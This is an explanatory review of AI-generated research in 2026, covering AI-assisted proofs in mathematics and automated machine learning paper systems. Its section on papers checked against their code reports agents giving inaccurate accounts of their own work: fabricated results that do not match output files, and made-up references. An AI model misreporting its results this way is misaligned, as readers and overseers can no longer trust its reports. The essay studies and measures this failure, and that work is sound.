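A field may rank early on this list because its easiest questions are easy to check, even though its important ones are not. *AutoResearch AI* makes this point about the computational and formal sciences. Running the code shows whether a program works or a score rises, but not whether the claim matters or holds elsewhere. Machine learning is especially prone to this problem because researchers optimise the same scores they use to judge progress. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this lets methods improve without a theory of why they work.

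Nathan Lambert takes this objection further in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). In his experience, machine learning research depends on looking through data, building intuition and sometimes committing a large training run to a hunch. He argues that rapid trial and error to improve a narrow score can make a model a bit better, but doesn't produce the kind of idea that led someone to train GPT-3.

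Even if Lambert is right about the big ideas, much of a field's output doesn't depend on them. Greenblatt believes that a lot of current progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting research, where fast engineers with only moderate judgment would still make a large difference. Lambert's objection is therefore more useful for predicting what the first AI-generated papers will contain than where they will appear. They should be mostly incremental, and a field could have thousands of them without making progress on its central problems.

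### Fields accept different things as a paper

The order also depends on what a field's journals accept. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes a ladder of claims for experimental fields: a candidate from a computer model, a finding supported by laboratory tests, an independently replicated finding, a causal mechanism, and a claim about practical use. An agent can produce a candidate, such as a molecule that might block a protein, without laboratory work. AI-generated biology could therefore appear soon after computational physics if biology journals accept such candidates as papers, but it will have to wait for experiments if they also require laboratory confirmation.

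Clinical research is last in the table because of its trials, but the field also publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess existing studies. According to *AutoResearch AI*, medical research systems are strongest at this kind of work, including searching the literature, screening studies and extracting data. A fully AI-generated review could therefore appear years before a fully AI-generated trial. Such a review would still need checking, because one wrongly extracted number can change its conclusion.

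### How a field can move up the order

People can make a field easier to verify. In Wei's example, writing good test cases for a programming problem in advance makes every later solution quick to check. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* proposes something similar for science. The AI lists the assumptions it wants to add, a person approves or rejects each one, and Lean checks the reasoning that follows from the approved ones. This would catch faulty deductions, but an approved assumption could still be false.

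Robots can check results automatically in some laboratories, as test cases do for software, but this automation doesn't transfer easily between disciplines. *Virtual Laboratories* (2025) reports that the best robot scientists still handle narrowly defined tasks and that each new discipline takes a lot of work to automate. Cost trends also differ between fields. Tomašev and colleagues contrast genome sequencing, which has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude, with drug development, where the inflation-adjusted cost of an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years.

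## What has AI produced in mathematics and other theoretical work?

AI systems solved or helped to solve several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's model Claude. But in two studies that counted failures as well as successes, AI reached a correct and meaningful answer to only 2% to 3% of the open problems it tried.

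### From two thirds of the zeros to all of them

The Riemann zeta function takes in a complex number, which can be pictured as a point on a plane, and returns another. The points where it returns zero, called its zeros, determine how much the count of prime numbers differs from the expected count. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros except the trivial ones lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros do.

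That month, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (agents started by another agent). They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

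Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of one subagent's three and a half hours of work. Claude had asked the subagent to develop an idea for limiting the number of zeros off the line. The idea didn't work, so the subagent used the same mathematical object in a way Claude had not suggested, and claimed a result.

The final argument combines existing work. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery derived a result about the zeros by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and later mathematicians removed that assumption from some of his techniques. Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* removes it from Montgomery's original deduction. The proof represents the zeros by a kind of matrix in which those on the line contribute positive parts and those off it contribute negative parts. It then uses two totals to put a lower limit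 on the matrix's rank, which is the number of its eigenvalues λ that are not zero. The simplest inequality of this kind, for a symmetric matrix, is

rank ≥ (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the eigenvalues add up to 3 and their squares add up to 5, the number of nonzero eigenvalues is at least 3²/5 = 1.8, so there must be at least two. This inequality is useful because one can sometimes compute both sums without knowing the individual eigenvalues. Keeping track of the signs lets the proof work even if some zeros are off the line.

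Claude's subagents checked the result by looking for counterexamples, proving it again from scratch and searching 54 papers for an earlier version. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the paper, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and another Anthropic employee worked with Claude to produce a proof in Lean. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that a separate proof by a different method later gave the same bounds. The project comes close to AI-generated research. An earlier version of Claude's paper credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians take responsibility for communicating it.

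On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code, although Anthropic had not expected these techniques to lead to one. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering it towards certain approaches while it proposed and developed arguments. *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a post on the blog Off the Kuff, reproduces a news report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. An expert therefore contributed much more to this proof than to the August result.

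The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. These checks therefore cover whether the formal statement matches the intended one, which Lean can't check.

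The proof is still hard to understand. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran checking software on the shorter version and found no errors. He has also written a 265-page account of the proof's ideas with help from three AI systems, but it is incomplete.

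### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth, or whether some quantity in it can become infinite in finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

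Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof, and that a Lean version took another 17 hours. The proof applies when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. It doesn't settle the case without a force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. The Clay Institute nevertheless announced on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", and left evaluating the proof and assigning credit to a deliberately unhurried process.

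An independent team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the argument in the 166-page paper, which people still have to check.

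Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked on this approach before OpenAI, developing a programme for producing breakdowns with an irregular force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, extended it to smooth forces with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They obtained breakdowns in two related systems of equations and published Lean proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), they also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

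The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, partly because the dispute involves two separate claims. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. But Buckmaster also says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of the pair's progress, which could be true even if nobody at OpenAI saw the prompts. News that a problem is within reach may be very useful to a company deciding where to spend millions of dollars on computing.

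Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

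OpenAI did not publish the prompts for its 700 mathematics manuscripts, so it is unclear how much people contributed to them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that results without one may contain errors.

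Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but the true share with errors is probably higher, since no one can carefully read hundreds of papers in a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

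Readers disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A mathematician wrote in Information Age that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But an unreadable paper can contain a simple argument. One manuscript proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in 49 pages. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University condensed its argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

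OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof shows that the theory is mathematically sound, the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean proof matched the problem and said in November that they were satisfied. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists do not claim to understand fully.

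| Case | Human input | Computing | Checking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | A non-mathematician set the problem and encouraged the model | 31 million output tokens | Lean, experts and a second proof | Confirmed, then overtaken by the full proof |
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | OpenAI set the problem; the origin of the ideas is in dispute | About 130 billion output tokens | Lean; human review incomplete | Lean proof and paper do not match; credit undecided |
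| 722 manuscripts, October | Unclear, as the prompts are unpublished | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Lean for about 42% of main results | Three withdrawn and 14 revised within a day |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | An expert steered the model | About six weeks with an internal model | Lean and several independent checkers | Certified; explanation incomplete |

### How many attempts survive checking

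We can't calculate a success rate from these cases because companies chose which results to announce. In August, for example, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve.

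The October release gave the total number of problems, 4,000, which allows a rough estimate. The 372 families equal about 9% of that total, but a family can contain solutions to several problems, and the figure predates independent checking. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well.

Some studies start from a fixed list of problems, which makes failures easier to count. Many use the questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Bloom lists a problem as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution, so one may already exist. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

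Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise a 2026 study in which AI and people together screened 700 Erdős problems. The study makes it possible to estimate the survival rate, the share of claimed results that remain correct, new and useful after experts check them.

| Step | Number left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Problems screened | 700 | |
| Candidate solutions flagged | 212 | 30% |
| Candidates graded | 200 | 94% |
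| Correct | 63 | 32% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 21% |
| Also new | At most 6 | Under half |

The last row follows from the finding that most of the meaningful solutions were rediscoveries. Reviewers graded about 15 candidates for each meaningful solution and at least 33 for each new one, so at most 3% of the graded candidates were new solutions. These covered less than 1% of the original problems. Four fifths of the correct answers were not meaningful. A proof checker alone would not have removed them, because a proof can be valid and still worthless if it answers a trivial reading of the question.

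Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 68 open Erdős problems from its FrontierMath series. The model solved two of them (3%) on a fixed budget, although it scores 98% on the series' hardest problems with known answers. A larger budget might raise the number of open problems solved, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run shows that a company can use much more computing on a single problem.

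A third project compiled its own list of about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers. Automated grading selected 77 results, or 1.2% of the candidates. Experts reviewed only 15 of these, and one later turned out to be already known, so we don't know how many of the 77 are correct and new.

### The Purdue experiment

Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, used ordinary AI subscriptions for their experiment with agents that choose their own questions. They had previously built tools that kept a person involved at every step, but never got a result from those tools that they could judge. When they stopped directing the agents, they had results within a day. The comparison was not controlled, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from newer models.

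Their procedure has three parts:

1. **A scope.** This ranged from quantum interior-point methods for sparse problems, which use quantum computers for a type of optimisation, to a whole field. Some prompts also gave a researcher's interests, so that the agents could judge what was relevant.
2. **Resources.** The agents usually built their own collection of papers. They had full access to one computer and could install software.
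3. **A standing instruction.** The prompt asked for substantial, original and correct contributions. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. The agents had to keep negative results, correct any errors they found and treat a publishable result as a milestone, not as a reason to stop.

The two researchers later asked the agents to write papers and to prove in Lean whatever the agents thought worth proving. Five fresh agents reviewed each stage of a paper, and the cycle repeated until the reviewers found no major problem. The researchers sometimes made general requests about presentation or relevance but did not comment on particular results.

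Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the earliest used the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running one company's model checked work produced by the other's. Four subscriptions cost $800 a month in total. At the companies' per-token prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000, or roughly $330 per potential paper. That doesn't include the time people would need to review the work, which the researchers estimated at several months.

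#### What the agents produced

The agents produced material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas. Of these, 22 are complete drafts, nine are summarised together in one long document, and 14 are only notes. Of the complete drafts, 14 are about mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which is optimisation where some variables must be whole numbers, five are about quantum interior-point methods, and one each is about thermodynamics, transport theory and how particles clump together. The agents also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis, but no one has run any of them.

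Most of the claimed advances are modest. The thermodynamics draft, for example, is about how large a system's surroundings must be for the system to behave as if they were infinite. Earlier work showed that a size of order N² is enough for a system of N particles, and the draft claims that the threshold is of order N^(3/2) in the cases it studies. For 10,000 particles, this reduces the figure from 100 million to 1 million, ignoring constant factors. A few drafts claim larger advances, such as the disproof of a published conjecture.

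The agents also found some of their own mistakes. They had built a program that computes lower bounds for optimisation problems and produces certificates that another program can check. At first they reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later agent found that the checker had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the original bounds, or 70%, passed a recheck. After repairs, a new run certified 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but the agents had not proved them.

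#### What the researchers do not claim

Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of the output they had checked. They don't claim that the rest is correct or new, or estimate how much of it is. Some results have Lean proofs, but they had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the drafts' claims. They expect the drafts to do about as well in review as a batch of human-written papers, with some needing major revision and some failing. They make no claim about which company's model is better.

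### What follows for ordinary theoretical research

The Purdue experiment is better evidence about ordinary research than the famous proofs, because the researchers set only a scope and released all the output. It shows that agents can produce plausible papers in several theoretical fields without a ready-made problem or an automatic score, and that this no longer takes an AI company's budget. It doesn't show how much of the output is useful. If most of the 45 potential papers prove correct and meaningful, the agents did several years of one researcher's work in a few weeks. At the 6.5% rate of correct and meaningful answers in the Erdős screening, about three would qualify. The true number could be much higher than three, because agents that choose their own questions can avoid those they can't answer.

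Gusev and Bernal Neira answer the objection that the results are trivial by asking why the agents' literature searches didn't find them already published. Researchers leave many easy results unpublished because nobody needs them, so this reply is weak. Expert judgments of whether the results matter would be a better answer, but the experiment doesn't yet have enough of them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as cherry-picked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that people could previously suspect AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That suspicion no longer holds, because they had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. He is right about the choice of problem, but Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August and needed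 an expert's guidance when it later succeeded. The proof is strong evidence that AI and an expert can together solve an extremely hard problem, but it gives a mathematician with a different problem very little basis for estimating the chance that an agent will solve it.

### Mathematicians' objections

More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration in September that AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark is "detrimental to the science of mathematics". Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that anyone with access to the models can now attempt famous problems, so such work will happen whether or not people approve. This is a good reason to doubt that a boycott would stop the work, but it doesn't address the claim that the work does harm.

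Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, describes one such harm in a statement that Willison quotes. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Alessandro Masullo is already an example. He spent almost 12 years on his own unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him, according to his former supervisor, Brian Conrad. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that after Masullo's draft became public, people used AI to find possible problems in it.

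Poor citation can also deprive people of credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August paper used ideas from recent work without citing it properly. OpenAI has since consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to publish such results, and promises better citations and explanations. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the October manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better. The Association for Human Mathematics was not satisfied and called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

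Other critics object to proofs that nobody understands. Conrad called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was excited that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A human author usually learns from failed attempts which steps matter. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. Shorter versions and human explanations can recover some of it, as Radziwiłł's half page suggests, but someone has to do that work after the proof appears.

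Gusev and Bernal Neira also answer the objection that language models only recombine what they have read. They accept that models do this, but point out that much human research does too. The zeta result in August combined published methods, yet it raised a bound beyond the 41.6% that earlier mathematicians had reached. Combining known methods doesn't show whether models can also invent the new concepts that some problems may require.

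## What has AI produced in machine learning research?

AI systems can now write a complete machine learning paper, including the experiments, for about $9 to $3,800. The best systems often beat published methods when people supply the data and a way to score the results. But when agents received the open questions behind two unpublished papers, the papers' authors rejected both answers. We know of no wholly AI-generated paper that has passed the main track of a major machine learning conference.

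### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe the later version of The AI Scientist, which can start without a code template. It works in five steps:

1. **Ideas.** A person names an area of machine learning. The system builds up a list of research directions, each with a title, a reason to pursue it and a plan for experiments. It then searches the web and a database of papers, and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
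2. **Code.** The system writes a simple first version of the experiment, gets it to run, and tunes settings such as how fast the model learns.
3. **Experiments.** It tries many variations of the code in a branching search and builds on the best one. It also runs ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time to find out which parts matter. After each experiment it writes notes for later use.
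4. **Manuscript.** It fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots. Over 20 rounds, it looks for papers to cite and writes a justification for each.
5. **Review.** A language model writes five reviews of the paper. It then acts as the conference official who weighs the reviews and decides whether to accept.

Yamada and colleagues found that the papers scored higher when the system ran more experiments or used newer models. Those scores came from the system's own reviewer, which matches conference decisions about as well as human reviewers match one another.

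### The workshop test

In 2025, the team sent three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop on the limitations of deep learning, with the organisers' consent. People gave the system only the workshop's broad theme and did not edit the papers. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it under a rule set in advance. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

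The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three of the system's papers each had a 35% chance of acceptance, half the workshop's average, there would still be a 73% chance that at least one was accepted.

People also selected the most promising outputs at every stage. They chose the final three papers because the ideas suited the workshop, the code ran and matched the idea, and the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, alongside others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but the success rate across everything the system wrote is presumably lower than one in three.

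The team's own reviewers judged that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The system often produces underdeveloped ideas, code that does not implement the main idea correctly, and inaccurate citations. *ScientistOne* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports that an AI reviewer rejected all 15 papers tested from The AI Scientist. The papers averaged 3.1 for clarity but only 1.5 for soundness.

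### Has a wholly AI-generated paper passed a main track?

The strongest claim comes from the company Intology, which calls its system Zochi the first AI system to pass peer review independently at a top-ranked conference (*zochi publishes a paper*, a repost of Intology's announcement). Zochi's paper entered the main proceedings of ACL 2025, the leading conference for language processing. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, about 20% (ACL, 2025).

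The word "independently" is an overstatement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the conference's reviewers. Because people did part of the writing stage, the paper does not count as AI-generated research in the sense used here. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that a single announced acceptance is little evidence of how often a system succeeds.

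The closest case in 2026 to a wholly AI-generated paper passing a main track is the ALIFE paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, which people verified and edited before submission. A wholly AI-generated paper may have passed undetected, since authors can hide the AI's role.

Even a confirmed acceptance of an AI-produced paper would be limited evidence of its quality. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. During final checks for its 2026 conference, ACL (2026) found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature.

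### Open questions, judged by the people who asked them

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew the research question better than an ordinary reviewer does. They approached two research teams whose papers had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. Each team wrote out its central question without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agent's paper as if for a top conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

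One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, credits for graphics processors (GPUs) and full access to the web. People fixed a fault in the scaffold, granted the sixth day as an extension and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice specific to either question.

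The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Engineering failures were not the reason, since the agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce the results. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas similar to their own early approaches, but the agents went wrong mainly when judging what an experiment showed. They began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and abandoned it when the test failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which its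 reviewer called "a huge leap".

The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the study. They had plenty of money left to do so, as one had spent just over a third of its model budget by the end and the other about 40%.

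Two papers are a very small sample. The judges knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But when GPT-5.6 Sol was run on one of the questions in OpenAI's scaffold, it produced nearly all the same failures, so they are not limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and better scaffolds.

### Papers checked against their code

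*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined many more papers in less depth. Its scaffold, ResearchArena, gives a coding agent a field and short guidelines, and the agent then finds a question, runs experiments and writes the paper. Three agents each made three attempts per area in 13 areas of computer science, from compilers to computer vision, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

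The papers received competitive scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript. Papers by Anthropic's agent Claude Code averaged 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.34 for a sample of human papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected and 5.59 for a sample it had accepted. The tool's scores therefore barely separate rejected papers from accepted ones. Zhang and colleagues then had the three agents review every paper with access to its code and logs, and inspected all 117 themselves.

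| Agent and model | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Reported results did not match the files | Made-up references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% of papers | 36% of papers |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. Different reviewers gave the second set of scores, so stricter marking may explain part of the drop. It can't explain the mismatched results, because Zhang and colleagues compared the numbers in each paper with the experiments' output files.

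The agents failed in different ways. Codex wrote mostly cautious empirical studies, and its most common fault was running experiments too small to support a conclusion. Kimi Code tended to propose new methods, but often left out parts of what it had planned or reported numbers it had not obtained. It took about four hours per paper, compared with 13 for Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues repeated the GPU experiments on a faster processor and ruled out computing power as the bottleneck. Fabrication rates ranged from 5% to 77% within a single scaffold, which suggests that fabrication depends heavily on the agent and that developers can remove much of it.

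### Agents that choose their own questions

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave agents only a broad area, societal problems that an agent can study with open data, and reported every run instead of selecting the best papers. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol had to list recent technologies, look for problems in other fields that these technologies might help with, write at least 12 candidate questions and choose one. A second model criticised the agent's top five questions. A third model reran the finished study from its records before the agent revised the paper.

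All five runs produced a complete paper without research advice from people. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before the first draft and did all local computing on one laptop. None of the papers is about machine learning, though most use its products. Four of the five rely on the same kind of AI-processed satellite data, although no run had access to another.

The reviewing model reproduced the numbers in every first draft and objected mainly to how the agents interpreted them. In one paper, an agent tested whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water patterns. In the control test it had planned, shuffled data changed the results as much as the real data did. The abstract still presented the improvement from satellite data as a finding. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established any improvement.

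Only AI reviewers judged the final papers. Two models from other companies gave average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, at or near workshop level. They rated correctness well above generality and clarity, and neither clearly recommended any paper for a main track. Fujimura also discloses that the five runs depart from the registered plan by including a pilot whose result was already known when Fujimura decided to count it.

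The 13 earlier development runs suggest that people still have a large influence on the research questions when they set only the area. When the instructions named computer science, seven of one agent's 15 candidate questions were about storage, compression and similar topics, which resembled the limits the instructions had placed on the agent itself. The next version of the instructions dropped the field and added a sentence about societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about such problems. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the runs don't isolate the effect of that sentence.

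### ScientistTwo and the published methods it beat

The most favourable results come from Google's ScientistTwo. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave the system 107 problems from papers accepted by ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML (another leading machine learning conference), along with the papers' code. The system lists the published method's weaknesses, generates ideas to fix them and tests each idea on a small part of the benchmark. It runs the promising ones in full, drops parts that don't help, and writes a paper. An AI reviewer then criticises the draft, and the system runs extra experiments to answer the objections.

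ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems (80%). The average gain was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains raise the average. Nam and colleagues calculated the cost for 33 problems from NeurIPS papers, on which the system took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 per problem.

One of ScientistTwo's papers improves a forecasting method that looks up similar curves from the past. The new version separates each curve into slow trends and faster fluctuations, weights each part by how reliable it seems, and leaves out the old curves when they don't help. Across seven datasets, it reduced the average mean squared error by 2.5%, from 0.1940 to 0.1892, and the average mean absolute error by less than 0.2%. On one dataset, it did worse than the earlier method by both measures.

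#### What the supplied scores leave out

The 80% is less impressive than it sounds because ScientistTwo started with supplied code and benchmarks. Human researchers had already found a question worth asking, chosen data they could use to answer it and built a strong method to compare against. ScientistTwo had to find a change that raised the scores, then analyse it and write it up.

Raising a published score doesn't always take a new idea. AutoSOTA, a system that mostly searches for better settings, improved on published methods by a median of 2.7% across 105 papers. Nam and colleagues compare it with ScientistTwo on four ICLR problems, where AutoSOTA's median gain was 5.0% and ScientistTwo's was 2.2%. Four problems are too few to rank the systems, but the results show that a higher score alone is weak evidence of a scientific advance. Luck can also inflate ScientistTwo's gains, because the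 system chooses its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark.

#### What changes when the builders run the test

The people who built ScientistTwo also chose its problems and ran the evaluation. ScholarPeer, the AI reviewer that criticised the drafts, also graded the finished papers. On 49 of the problems, the average score it gave rose from 5.2 to 7.6 after two rounds of revision. The average from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the revisions, rose only from 5.6 to 5.7, though the share of papers it accepted rose from 49% to 69%. The revisions seem to have helped, but by much less than ScholarPeer's scores suggest.

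Nam and colleagues also recruited nine experienced human reviewers to compare 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers by people. On a scale where 3 means equal quality, ScientistTwo's papers scored 3.0 overall, 3.5 for baselines and benchmarks, and 2.9 for the soundness of the method. Their ratings are much better evidence than the AI reviews. But the sample includes only papers on problems the system had solved, and excludes the five NeurIPS problems on which it had failed. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet consistently match conference highlight papers.

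### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that reduce alignment failures, a problem that matters directly to AI companies. An alignment failure is unwanted behaviour in a model, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistake. The researchers chose ten failures that existing tests can measure.

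Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. An agent read a shared survey of the literature and a ranking of earlier attempts, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the cycle repeated for up to 48 hours. For each of three to five tests, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

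share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by neglecting one test. The program also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

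The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best AI method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the human ideas.

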